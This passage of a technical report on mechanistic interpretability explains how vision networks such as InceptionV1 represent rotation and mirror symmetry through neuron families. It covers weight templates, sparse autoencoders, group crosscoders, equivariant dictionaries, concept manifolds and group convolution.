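The study also helps explain why networks learn flips in particular. In the trained AlexNet, equivariance was highest for horizontal flips, lower for vertical flips and lowest for quarter turns. To find the cause, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on photographs of house numbers. In one version of the dataset, they mirrored half of the images and kept the original labels, so a mirrored 7 was still labeled 7. In another, they used the same images but gave the mirrored digits ten separate labels.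 Only the network trained with the original labels developed strong mirror-symmetric tuning, even for faces, which were not in its training data.

Invariance therefore required both mirrored images and labels that treated them as equivalent. This fits the idea that a network learns left-right symmetry because a dog is still a dog when it faces the other way. But the experiment measured invariance in the late layers, so the network with separate labels may still have had mirrored pairs of neurons, which would help it tell a 7 from its mirror image. Farzmahdi and colleagues also found no mirror-symmetric tuning in a vision transformer.

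### Equivariant to equivariant

When both layers contain families, an analyst has to consider two orientations, one in each layer. The clearest case is the curve circuit described at the start, in which early detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues took four detectors from each layer, spaced a quarter turn apart, and compared the weights between the two sets.

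The weights follow a general rule. Let a be an early feature, b a later feature and T a transformation such as a quarter turn. Then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The connection between two features depends only on their relative angle. The connection from "up" to "up" therefore matches the one from "right" to "right", and the connection from "up" to "right" matches the one from "right" to "down". Convolution enforces the same rule for position, but the network learned the rule for rotations during training, and it holds only approximately.

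The short form of the rule hides an important detail. Each connection is a grid of weights, called a *kernel*, and rotating the features also rotates the grid. If u is a position in the kernel, measured from its centre, the full rule is

W_(T(a)→T(b))(Tu) = W_(a→b)(u).

In an invented example, the kernel from "up" to "up" has the rows (−1 −1 −1), (2 2 2) and (−1 −1 −1). Its positive weights lie along the tangent, which is horizontal for an upward-bulging curve. The kernel from "right" to "right" must have its positive weights in the middle column, so each of its rows is (−1 2 −1). If three early "right" detectors, stacked vertically in that column, each respond with 1, the rotated kernel gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An analyst who used the "up" kernel without rotating it would get −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 and wrongly predict that the later detector does not respond.

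We can check that the full rule makes the later family equivariant. Suppose we rotate the picture by a quarter turn. Because the early family is equivariant, T(a) now responds at position Tu as a did at position u. T(b) multiplies this response by W_(T(a)→T(b))(Tu), which the rule sets equal to W_(a→b)(u). Each term in T(b)'s sum therefore equals the matching term in b's sum before the turn, so the two sums are equal. If b and T(b) also have the same bias, T(b) now responds exactly as b did.

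### Counting the templates

Four early orientations feeding four later ones give 16 kernels. The table shows the clockwise angle from the early detector to the later one.

| Early detector | Later "up" | Later "right" | Later "down" | Later "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0° | +90° | 180° | −90° |
| Right | −90° | 0° | +90° | 180° |
| Down | 180° | −90° | 0° | +90° |
| Left | +90° | 180° | −90° | 0° |

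Each angle occurs four times, and the rule makes the four kernels at each angle rotated copies of one another, so an analyst needs four templates instead of 16 kernels. In general, n orientations feeding n others give n² kernels but only n relative angles. Ten curve detectors in each layer would therefore need 10 templates instead of 100 kernels.

Mirror symmetry reduces the number of templates further. Flipping the picture horizontally leaves an upward-bulging curve unchanged and turns a right-bulging curve into a left-bulging one. If the weights share this symmetry, the kernel from "up" to "left" is the mirror image of the kernel from "up" to "right". The templates for +90 and −90 degrees therefore merge, which leaves three. With ten orientations, merging mirror-image templates leaves six: one for 0 degrees, one for 180, and one for each of the four pairs in between.

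The flip also constrains the kernels for 0 and 180 degrees. It leaves "up" and "down" curves unchanged, so a kernel that connects "up" to either of them must be its own mirror image. In a five-by-five kernel, the two right-hand columns must mirror the two left-hand ones, so only 15 of the 25 weights are independent. With perfect symmetry, 15 + 15 + 25 = 55 weights would determine all 400 weights in the 16 kernels.

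Hue families follow the same rule, except that their kernels do not rotate, because changing the hue doesn't move anything in the picture. Olah and colleagues traced the weights between two layers of colour centre-surround neurons. Neurons excite those with the same hue in the next layer and tend to inhibit those with slightly different hues. In the later layers, weights between very different hues are close to zero, perhaps because the network has already separated them. With 12 hues in each layer, the 144 kernels would reduce to 12. The two directions around the colour wheel need not be equivalent, so a step towards yellow may have different weights from a step towards blue.

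A family of neurons can be equivariant to one property and invariant to another. Line detectors are excited by colour-contrast detectors when the colour changes across the line and inhibited when it changes along the line, whatever the hues. A hypothetical full set of 72 contrast detectors, with 12 orientations and 6 hues, would connect to six line detectors through 432 kernels. Because hue doesn't matter, swapping a contrast detector's two colours doesn't change the kernel, and that swap is the same as a half turn of the detector. The kernels therefore depend only on the angle between the contrast and the line, which has six possible values in steps of 30 degrees, so six templates would be enough to describe them all.

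These counts apply to perfect families. Olah and colleagues chose their curve detectors for clean weights and even spacing, and their hue neurons for simple connections. Neurons that respond to a range of hues have more complicated weights. The counts also cover only individual circuits. How much work an analyst saves across a whole model depends on how many of its neurons belong to families.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors

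If a few templates and a rule determine the weights, a person should be able to write them without training a network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from lines and edges, then used the main ideas to construct a network by hand.

Olah called the result a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rebuilding a program without copying its code. It had hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. The program's small size suggests that the weights have a compact description, as they would if they came from rotated templates.

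The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible reading of the weights, because if the explanation had missed a step, detectors built from it would probably have failed.

The reconstruction shows that the proposed circuit is sufficient for detecting curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses exactly the same method. Different weights can produce similar responses, and responses to drawn curves don't show how the two sets of neurons compare on textured photographs. An analyst still has to examine the weights of a particular neuron in InceptionV1 to show that it follows the proposed circuit.

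### When symmetric behaviour implies symmetric weights

The calculation above showed that symmetric weights produce symmetric behaviour. Analysts often need to reason in the other direction, inferring symmetric weights from the symmetric behaviour they observe in a network or family.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that a network can be invariant even if its hidden layer is not equivariant. Their simplest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x₁), which the output layer multiplies by zero. The output is always zero, so the network is invariant to swapping the inputs. But the hidden layer is not equivariant, because it has no matching neuron that computes ReLU(x₂).

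The hidden neuron in that example is useless, and setting its weights to zero would make every layer equivariant without changing the output. Another of their examples is closer to real images. Suppose a texture, such as an elephant's skin, always appears in several orientations in the same photograph. A network with limited capacity can detect the texture in one orientation and ignore the others. Flipping these photographs doesn't change the network's output, although it has no mirrored version of its detector. To reveal that the mirrored detector is missing, an analyst would need to test the network on images that contain the texture in only one orientation.

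In other cases the inference does hold. Bökman and Kahl prove it for a network with two layers and a ReLU between them, provided that both weight matrices are square and invertible. The proof relies on the fact that, for a layer to be equivariant, the transformation has to give the same result whether it acts before or after ReLU. A transformation that adds the values of two neurons doesn't meet this requirement. If the values are 2 and −1, adding them first gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU first gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The only transformations that always meet the requirement are those that reorder neurons and multiply them by positive numbers.

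InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so if each of its layers is equivariant, neurons swapping places is nearly the only form that equivariance can take. This may help explain why analysts find such neurons in the network.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues prove a much more general result for deep networks in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026). If a network is equivariant as a whole and its weights are *identifiable*, there is a version that computes the same function and in which every layer is equivariant. Weights are identifiable if any others that compute the same function differ from them only in simple ways, such as the order of the neurons. The network can also contain inactive or duplicate neurons, as long as the smaller network without them is identifiable.

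The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a classifier that ignores left-right flips. Mirroring the picture has the same effect as mirroring the filters in the first layer, so the network computes the same function with either the original or the mirrored filters. If the weights are identifiable up to the order of the neurons, the mirrored filters must be the original filters in a different order. Each filter therefore either is its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner. The same argument applies to the later layers.

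The theorem does not yet cover InceptionV1, which uses ReLU. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with some other non-linear steps, including the hyperbolic tangent, but it remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks. One difficulty is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons with opposite weights can pass a signal through unchanged and no longer need to swap. Shahverdi and colleagues also leave out skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers and are common in modern networks.

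Their experiments show the effect of these conditions in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a penalty for responding differently to mirrored images. With the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function, the first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or came in mirrored pairs, sometimes with the signs reversed. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that satisfies the same identity, a network trained to reproduce its input learned many pairs of opposite filters instead. In a small attention network, two of the eight attention heads, which gather information from the image in parallel, swapped roles when the image was mirrored. Symmetry can therefore appear between units larger than neurons, though this is only one example.

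### Evidence from trained ReLU networks

Although the theory is incomplete for ReLU networks, a thought experiment by Bökman and Kahl gives a reason to expect mirrored weights in them. Two networks start as mirror images of each other and train on the same photographs, except that every photograph is mirrored for the second. They remain mirror images throughout training. If mirrored photographs are as common as the originals, both networks are equally likely results.

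Bökman and Kahl combine this with an earlier conjecture that networks trained on the same data are usually close to each other once their neurons are reordered to match. If that is right, reordering the mirrored network's neurons can make its weights nearly match the original's. The original network must then contain approximate mirrored partners for its own neurons.

To test this, they mirrored all the filters of a trained network, reordered the channels to match the original as well as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. The averaged network should work well only if the partners match closely. They measured the loss of accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy before averaging.

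For ordinary VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss was 4.0%, only slightly lower than the 5.1% from averaging two separately trained networks. Also training the networks to give the same output for mirrored images reduced the loss to 0.2%, compared with 3.7% for two separately trained networks of this kind. The second comparison is much better evidence that a network that behaves symmetrically also has symmetric weights.

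On ImageNet, two ordinary ResNet50 classifiers lost 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. Another group had reported a loss of 20 points for averaging two separate ResNet50s. Training to ignore mirroring reduced the loss to less than half a point. But four ResNet50s trained without labels, by self-supervised methods, lost between 6 and 12 points, even though their training had encouraged them to ignore flips, among other changes.

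An analyst can therefore expect mirrored weights in an image classifier, but how closely they match depends on how the classifier was trained. These experiments cover only horizontal flips, so they don't show how closely the weights of rotated families match. The averaging test gives one number for the whole network, so it can't show that the weights in a particular circuit match.

### Checking a template against each member

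Before using one circuit to explain a family, an analyst should compare the family's template with the weights of every member. One way is to leave out the member under test, rotate the other members' kernels to a common angle, and average them to make the template. The analyst can then rotate the template to the missing member's angle and compare the two kernels. Leaving the member out matters in a small family because its quirks would otherwise become part of the template.

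Suppose the template for "right" to "right" has three rows of (−1 2 −1), as before, but the last row of the actual kernel is (−1 0 −1), so one weight is 0 instead of 2. The squared difference is 4, and the template's squared weights sum to 18, so the relative error is 4/18, or about 0.22. For the vertical stack of three responses, the template predicts 6 and the actual kernel gives 4. The analyst can still describe the neuron as a curve detector, but should record that the lower end of the curve adds nothing to its response.

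A small error in a weight can have a large effect on the network's behaviour if the input neuron is often active, but has little effect if that neuron rarely fires. Multiplying each difference between the member's weights and the template by the input neuron's typical response accounts for this. A more direct test is to replace the member's weights with the template and run the network again on a set of images. If the neuron's responses and the network's predictions barely change, the template is adequate for those images.

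Rotating a kernel by 36 degrees requires interpolation, as with images, and a five-by-five grid has only 25 values to interpolate from. The analyst can again compare opposite members first, because a half turn is exact and interpolation can't cause any mismatches.

Connections that the template leaves out are also worth examining. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives the example of neuron 181 in conv2d2, which appears to detect a contrast between two textures and so already has some spatial structure. Its weights to the high-low detector 3a:70 are arranged like those of an ordinary high-frequency input, perhaps with a slight positive bias. If the neuron supported the detector by signalling a boundary, as one might reasonably predict, the kernel would instead have a stripe of positive weights down the middle. The researchers suggest that the neuron may simply respond more strongly to high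 frequencies.

A useful record of this exception would name the two neurons, describe the predicted and actual kernels, and state how much the detector's response changes when the analyst replaces the actual kernel with the predicted one. Without that measurement, a reader can't tell whether the exception affects the explanation or is a minor irregularity in the weights.

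## Incomplete families and features spread over several neurons

So far, this report has treated each feature in a family as a single neuron. In mixed3b, this leaves some orientations missing from the curve family. It also leaves no obvious family for the double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different angles. Both problems could arise because the network represents some features with combinations of neurons. A combination could represent a curve orientation that has no neuron of its own, and a neuron might respond to two things because it takes part in two combinations.

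### Superposition

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, one curve neuron might be tuned to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 70 degrees. If their responses are written as a pair of numbers, these two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a curve at 35 degrees excites both neurons equally, its direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the two neurons represent three features.

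Spreading features over several neurons makes the responses ambiguous. For example, (0.5, 0.5) could come from one curve at 35 degrees, or from two fainter curves at 0 and 70 degrees in the same place. This causes few problems if the features are rare, because two will seldom occur at the same position.

The example also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. The first neuron responds to curves at 0 and 35 degrees, which an analyst would call broad tuning. If the third feature were a dog's ear instead of a curve, the same neuron would seem to respond to two unrelated things.

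### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction in a learned *dictionary*, and f_i(x) says how strongly that entry is active. The part of the autoencoder that computes the values f_i is the encoder, and the part that adds up the directions is the decoder. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons.

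With so many entries, there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. Training therefore minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the price of using entries. (The directions here have length 1.) In the example above, rebuilding (0.5, 0.5) from the curves at 0 and 70 degrees takes two activations of 0.5, which add up to 1. The entry for 35 degrees rebuilds it alone with an activation of 0.71. The penalty favours the single curve, which is probably right for most photographs but would be wrong for the rare one that contains both fainter curves. Some autoencoders use a different rule, called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

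### The missing curve detectors

In June 2024, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the five early vision layers of InceptionV1. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. In mixed3b, the dictionary covered only the branch with five-by-five templates, where the curve neurons are, and had eight times as many entries as the branch has neurons.

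Gorton then tested the entries with drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some entries closely matched known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, responding most strongly at orientations that no neuron covered. The layer's activations therefore distinguish curves at those orientations, although the test does not show that later layers use the difference.

The dictionary also separated the functions of some neurons. Neuron 359 in mixed3b, a double curve detector, split mainly into three entries, one for each of the two curves and a leftover double curve detector. Gorton suspected the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve entry fell and those of the two single curve entries rose. A higher penalty normally reduces activations,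 so the increase in the single curve entries suggests the response was moving to them from the double curve entry.

Neuron 376 in the same layer responds to object boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. It split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Olah's team could not categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1. The dictionary broke it down into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor detectors, so it contributes to several families.

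Gorton calls the work a very early report. It gives examples that Gorton believes are representative, but no count of how many neurons split cleanly or how many entries remain hard to interpret. Because many features in mixed3b are spread across branches, a dictionary for one branch will also miss some of them.

### A separate entry for every orientation

Dictionaries fill gaps in families but also make the families longer. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no information about which images are rotated copies of others. Curves at 0 and 45 degrees produce different activations, and the sparsest description gives each its own entry. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) point out in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* that the number of entries per feature therefore grows in proportion to the size of the group.

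Suppose that a layer represents 500 features, each at 8 orientations. The dictionary needs 500 × 8 = 4,000 entries, and an analyst has to label them all. Symmetric features such as lines and circles need fewer entries. The dictionary doesn't mark the eight curve entries as rotated versions of the same feature, so the analyst again has to group them by eye.

### Group crosscoders

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, which Gorton published later in 2024, builds the transformations into the dictionary. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that works on several sets of activations at once, such as those from different layers. In a group crosscoder, the sets come from transformed copies of the same image. Gorton used 16 rotations in 22.5-degree steps, each with and without a flip, for a total of 32 transformations.

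For each photograph, the program runs InceptionV1 on all 32 versions and reads the activations of mixed3b at the same point of the scene each time. It uses only points inside a circle, to avoid the edges of the rotated pictures. The encoder receives only the activations for the untransformed photograph, but the decoder predicts all 32 sets. Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one per transformation. Mixed3b has 480 neurons, so an entry contains 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers.

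The blocks make relatives easy to recognise. With only four rotations, the entry for an upward-bulging curve would contain the layer's typical responses to curves that bulge

(up, right, down, left),

and the entry for a right-bulging curve would contain (right, down, left, up). Moving the blocks one place along turns one entry into the other. The crosscoder's similarity score for entries i and j is the highest cosine similarity over all such rearrangements:

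S_ij = max over g of cos(d_i, g·d_j).

When Gorton mapped the entries using this score, they formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah's team had found by hand. Some clusters had an internal order. For example, the cluster for divots and corners ran from angular shapes to curved ones.

The blocks within one entry also show the feature's symmetry. The blocks in a curve entry repeat only after 360 degrees, while those in a line entry repeat every 180 degrees. An analyst can use this to work out how many members to expect without knowing in advance that the feature is a line.

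The clusters were sharper than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but the comparison was uneven. The map for the ordinary autoencoder used plain cosine similarity, which misses features that match only after rotation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder.

The method also does not remove the repetition. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so the crosscoder still learns separate entries for upward-bulging and right-bulging curves. In the earlier example, it groups the 4,000 entries into families and makes each entry eight times as long.

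### One code and a matrix

Erdogan and Lucic try to remove the repetition itself with an *equivariant sparse autoencoder*. It describes an image with a code that stays the same when the image rotates, and uses a separate matrix to account for the rotation. Let ψ(x) be the activations for image x, and let g be a quarter turn. The matrix M should satisfy

ψ(gx) ≈ Mψ(x),

so that two quarter turns correspond to M², and p quarter turns to Mᵖ. If E is the encoder and D the decoder, the autoencoder should satisfy

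D(E(ψ(gᵖx))) ≈ ψ(x).

The decoder returns the activations for the image in its standard, or *canonical*, orientation, whatever the angle of the input. Multiplying these by Mᵖ gives the activations for the rotated image.

For the four curve detectors from the start of the report, an ordinary dictionary would store a separate list of their responses for each of the four directions. The equivariant version stores only the list for the upward-bulging curve, (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.2), as a single "curve" entry, and M is the matrix that moves every value one place along.

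Training has two steps, which can run in either order. One trains the encoder and decoder to return the canonical activations from every rotated version. The other fits M to the network's actual responses, so the method does not assume that the network is perfectly equivariant. M starts as the identity matrix, which is already correct if the network is invariant. The encoder has two layers because a single layer may fail to learn invariance, but the decoder still just adds up dictionary directions.

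For groups that include flips, a second matrix, R, describes the flip. The results below come from Erdogan and Lucic's revised version of the paper, which also tests two other training objectives. One encourages equal codes for all versions of an image, and the other encourages equal outputs.

The equivariant decoder can be much smaller than the alternatives. With 256 activations per image, the 4,000 directions of the ordinary dictionary contain 1,024,000 numbers, and a group crosscoder with 500 entries of 8 blocks each contains the same number. The equivariant decoder needs 500 × 256 = 128,000 numbers plus 65,536 for M, a total of 193,536.

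### Testing the equivariant version

Erdogan and Lucic began with a toy model. They made artificial activations from known features, each in several transformed versions, so they could check how closely the learned entries matched the true features. The equivariant autoencoders recovered and detected the features better than the baselines, although they rebuilt the activations less accurately. This held for features with 8, 16 and 32 versions. The toy model has exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the results show that the training works but don't show whether real networks have this structure.

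For a more realistic test, they used three datasets: simple drawings with one of eight shapes in each quarter, 10,000 photographs of galaxies, and 41,906 photographs of single blood cells. For the drawings, they studied a convolutional network, an MLP (a plain network without convolutions) and a vision transformer. For the galaxies and cells, they used networks that other researchers had trained on such images.

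M explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations for transformed drawings in all three networks, with and without flips. But if a network's activations barely change when the image rotates, the score will be high even when M changes nothing, so the table also gives that baseline score for quarter turns. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the remaining variance that the learned M explains.

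| Images and network | Learned M | M changes nothing | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, convolutional network | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Drawings, MLP | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Drawings, vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxies, convolutional network | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The matrix captures nearly all of the change in the two small networks trained on the drawings, but between about a third and two thirds in the three larger, pretrained networks. The result for the drawings therefore can't be taken as typical of larger networks.

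Erdogan and Lucic then measured how useful the dictionary entries were by training *probes*, which are classifiers that answer a question using a small number of entries. They used 180 yes-or-no questions for the drawings, such as whether a picture contains a certain shape, or contains it in a certain orientation. With 16 entries per probe and 8 active entries per image, an ordinary autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect) on questions about shape alone, and the equivariant ones scored 0.87. On questions about shape and orientation, with flips included, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.55 and the equivariant ones 0.82 to 0.84.

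Some of the advantage on orientation may come from information that the ordinary autoencoder did not receive. For the drawings, the probes used the rebuilt activations, and rebuilding them includes multiplying by Mᵖ, where p is the number of quarter turns. The equations take p as given. Each kind of shape has one starting orientation and turns with the picture, so its orientation can be worked out from the kind of shape and p.

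The galaxy and blood cell probes avoid this problem because they used only the invariant codes. Among the dictionaries compared, the equivariant autoencoders again gave the best probes at every sparsity level. Probes on the network's raw activations often did better, although the equivariant codes matched them on galaxies once the probes could use enough entries. The argument for using a dictionary therefore depends on its entries being easier for people to understand, which probe scores don't measure.

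Better probes did not always come with better reconstruction. Compared with ordinary autoencoders of the same size, the equivariant ones reconstructed activations more accurately for the convolutional network and MLP trained on drawings, but less accurately for the vision transformer and generally for the galaxy and cell networks. Of the three training objectives, the equal-codes objective gave the worst galaxy probes and the best blood cell probes. Lower reconstruction accuracy is a concern for circuit tracing because the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct may also affect later layers.

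All the tests on real networks used either the four quarter turns or the eight transformations that combine those turns with flips. None used InceptionV1, whose ten curve neurons are about 36 degrees apart.

Photographs pose a further difficulty because their parts have different orientations. A photograph of a wheel contains curves at every angle, and rotating the photograph turns them all together. Suppose the encoder receives activations for a right-bulging curve at one position. The curve could come from an unrotated photograph, or it could be an upward-bulging curve in a photograph turned by 90 degrees. The activations are nearly the same in both cases, but the decoder should return different canonical activations. For a layer of local detectors, an analyst would probably need a canonical orientation for each patch instead of one for the whole picture.

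### Families as continuous curves

Group crosscoders and equivariant autoencoders start from a fixed list of transformations. But a curve can turn by any angle, so the analyst must choose how many orientations to use, such as 4, 10 or 16. As a drawn curve turns through a full circle, the layer's activation vector changes gradually and returns to its starting value, tracing a loop in activation space. On one view, this loop is the feature, and the neurons and dictionary entries are only sample points along it.

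Researchers call such loops, and similar surfaces with more dimensions, *manifolds*. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because we don't yet know whether real representations meet the strict mathematical definition.

The four curve detectors can show what describing a family as a loop involves. From their responses, calculate the pair

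(up − down, right − left).

For the upward-bulging curve, the pair is (0.9, 0). After a clockwise quarter turn it is (0, 0.9), so the pair has also turned by 90 degrees. The sum up − right + down − left is 0.5 before the turn, −0.5 after it and 0.5 again after a second quarter turn. It repeats every 180 degrees. The pair captures the first *harmonic* of orientation, a wave that completes one cycle per full turn, and the sum captures the second, which completes two.

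Fel and colleagues developed *block-sparse featurizers* to look for such structure without specifying it in advance. These divide the dictionary into blocks of several directions and limit how many blocks are active, not how many directions. One block can then represent a whole loop. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is badly suited to this because its activations can't be negative, so two perpendicular directions cover only a quarter of a circle.

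In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that a single block in InceptionV1 captured the rotation of curves as a continuous variable. They describe the curve neurons and Gorton's dictionary entries as fragments of it. The block also contained higher harmonics, and they suggest that curve-related neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees respond to the second harmonic.

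The same idea could account for the echoes in earlier curve detectors, which respond weakly to curves at the opposite angle. Let θ be the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, and suppose that the neuron computes

ReLU(0.3 cos θ + 0.7 cos 2θ).

The response is 1 at the preferred orientation, 0 at right angles to it and 0.4 at the opposite orientation. The weights are invented, but the calculation shows that a mixture of the first two harmonics is enough to produce an echo at the opposite orientation.

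The continuous view may apply well beyond curves. In DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision transformer, Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions and found that blocks effectively used between two and four on average across 32,000 concepts. One block covered the parts of an arch, from the bottom to the top. As with the dog heads with short and long snouts, the members of this family are not related by a group of transformations.

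### How many entries cover a loop?

If a feature is a loop, the number of dictionary entries for it may be weak evidence about the network. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no preferred positions. Dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 entries divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs, and adding entries still brought small improvements into the dozens. If an analyst found 24 "curve detectors" in such a dictionary, that number would reflect the dictionary's size rather than the number of features in the network.

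This could also use up dictionary entries that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues modelled training as a choice of how many entries to assign to each feature. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the error on a loop covered by n entries falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, dividing the common loop further reduces the total error more than covering rarer features does. In one simulation with a single loop of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million features.

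Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because neither α nor β is known for real networks. When their artificial points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the benefit of extra entries levelled off early. Curve detectors may be closer to this case, because a faint curve and a clear one at the same angle produce responses of different strengths.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed set of entries is active across the whole manifold and serves as its coordinates. In *shattering*, each entry covers its own stretch, where the others are inactive. *Dilution* lies in between, with many partly overlapping entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, they found mostly dilution. For example, individual entries had smoothly peaked tuning curves over a range of years,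 much like those of curve neurons. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one entry responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

Regrouping the entries is hard. Entries for distant parts of a loop can point in quite different directions, and comparing directions did not recover the groups in Bhalla and colleagues' tests. Looking at which entries tend to be active together and which exclude one another worked better. For a rotation family, an analyst can more directly rotate the image and see which entries become active instead.

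### Separate copies or one loop?

The harmonics do not show which view is right, because a perfect family of ten copies also contains them, as the example with four detectors shows. Any smooth response that repeats after a full turn is a sum of such waves, and Sun found them for hue even in an untrained network. Most of the evidence for loops comes from a small group of researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and independent replication would strengthen it.

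One experiment that could distinguish the two views is to train many dictionaries on the same layer, with different sizes and random starting points. If the network has a fixed set of separate curve features, the same orientations should recur across dictionaries, and extra entries should represent other features. If it has a loop, the preferred orientations should shift from one dictionary to the next, and larger dictionaries should divide the circle more finely. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that loops may explain why sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different entries.

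A stronger test would change the activations inside the network, starting from those for curves at 0 and 90 degrees. A point halfway along the loop between them should have the same effect on later layers as a curve at 45 degrees, while their straight average should act more like two faint curves at once. In the first harmonic, the average is just a weaker version of the 45-degree point, so telling the two apart requires the second harmonic, which doubles the angles. There, the original two curves lie at 0 and 180 degrees and cancel, while a real curve at 45 degrees lies at 90. If later curve neurons respond differently to the average and the halfway point, and respond to the halfway point as they do to a real 45-degree curve, the network is using the loop.

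Bhalla and colleagues did something similar in the language model. They moved its activations gradually from one value of a concept to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output changed smoothly. This supports the continuous view for some concepts in language. The equivalent experiment on InceptionV1's curves would have to include the orientations in the gaps between neurons. The later layers should respond poorly to those orientations if the separate-copies view is right, and about as well as to any others if the continuous view is right.

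The best description of the curve family may differ between the activations and the weights. Gorton's extra curve features and the single curve block support describing what mixed3b represents as a loop. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer's weights attach to individual neurons. An analyst can reasonably use the loop to determine which orientations the layer distinguishes, but still needs the ten unevenly spaced neurons to explain how the circuit computes them.

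## Building equivariance into the network

An analyst studying a learned family has to find its members, check that they match and allow for any that are missing. A designer can avoid this work by choosing an architecture in which the members share one set of weights. The family is then complete and evenly spaced, and its members match apart from small errors due to the pixel grid. But the designer has to choose the network's symmetries in advance, and the resulting network may differ from those most people use.

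Training on randomly rotated photographs encourages symmetry less strictly than constraining the weights does. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) points out that a network that learns to handle rotation perfectly on its training images is not guaranteed to do so on new ones. A constraint on the weights applies to every image. Unlike training on rotated photographs, it also lets the analyst identify which neurons belong together.

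### One Gabor filter

Convolution was the first step toward building equivariance into networks. Olah and colleagues note that the first layer of a network without convolution learns many copies of Gabor filters at different positions, angles and sizes. Convolution removes the need for copies at different positions, but the network still needs those that differ in angle, size or hue.

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, removed more of the repetition. They worked with sparse coding, which rebuilds a picture from a few entries in a learned dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations. Most entries in such a dictionary are edge detectors of the same kind. Bergstra and colleagues therefore learned a single filter u, and made every entry w by transforming it:

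w = shift(rotate(scale(u))).

Training changes only u, using the combined errors of all its copies, so an edge at any angle or position can help shape the filter. After training on 5,000 small photographs, u looked like a Gabor filter, which explains the paper's subtitle, "One Gabor to Rule them All". To reach the same accuracy on new photographs, the model needed about half as many active entries as ordinary sparse coding.

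The advantage was partly due to the small training set, which led the larger ordinary dictionaries to memorise some of the training photographs. The model also had only one layer, so it did not show how to build symmetry into the layers that combine edges into larger shapes.

### Group convolution for quarter turns

*Group convolution*, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, extends the idea to every layer. For rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, the first layer works as follows:

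1. The network learns one filter ψ.
2. The program makes three more filters by rotating ψ's grid of weights by 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
3. It slides all four filters over the picture, which gives four feature maps.

If r is the number of quarter turns and R is a quarter turn about the filter's centre, the response at position x is

F(x, r) = Σ_y Σ_k f_k(y) ψ_k( R⁻ʳ(y − x) ).

This is the ordinary convolution formula with a rotation added. When the picture turns by 90 degrees, each of the four maps turns too, and its contents move to the next map. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) calls this first step a *lifting convolution* because it adds a rotation axis to the feature maps.

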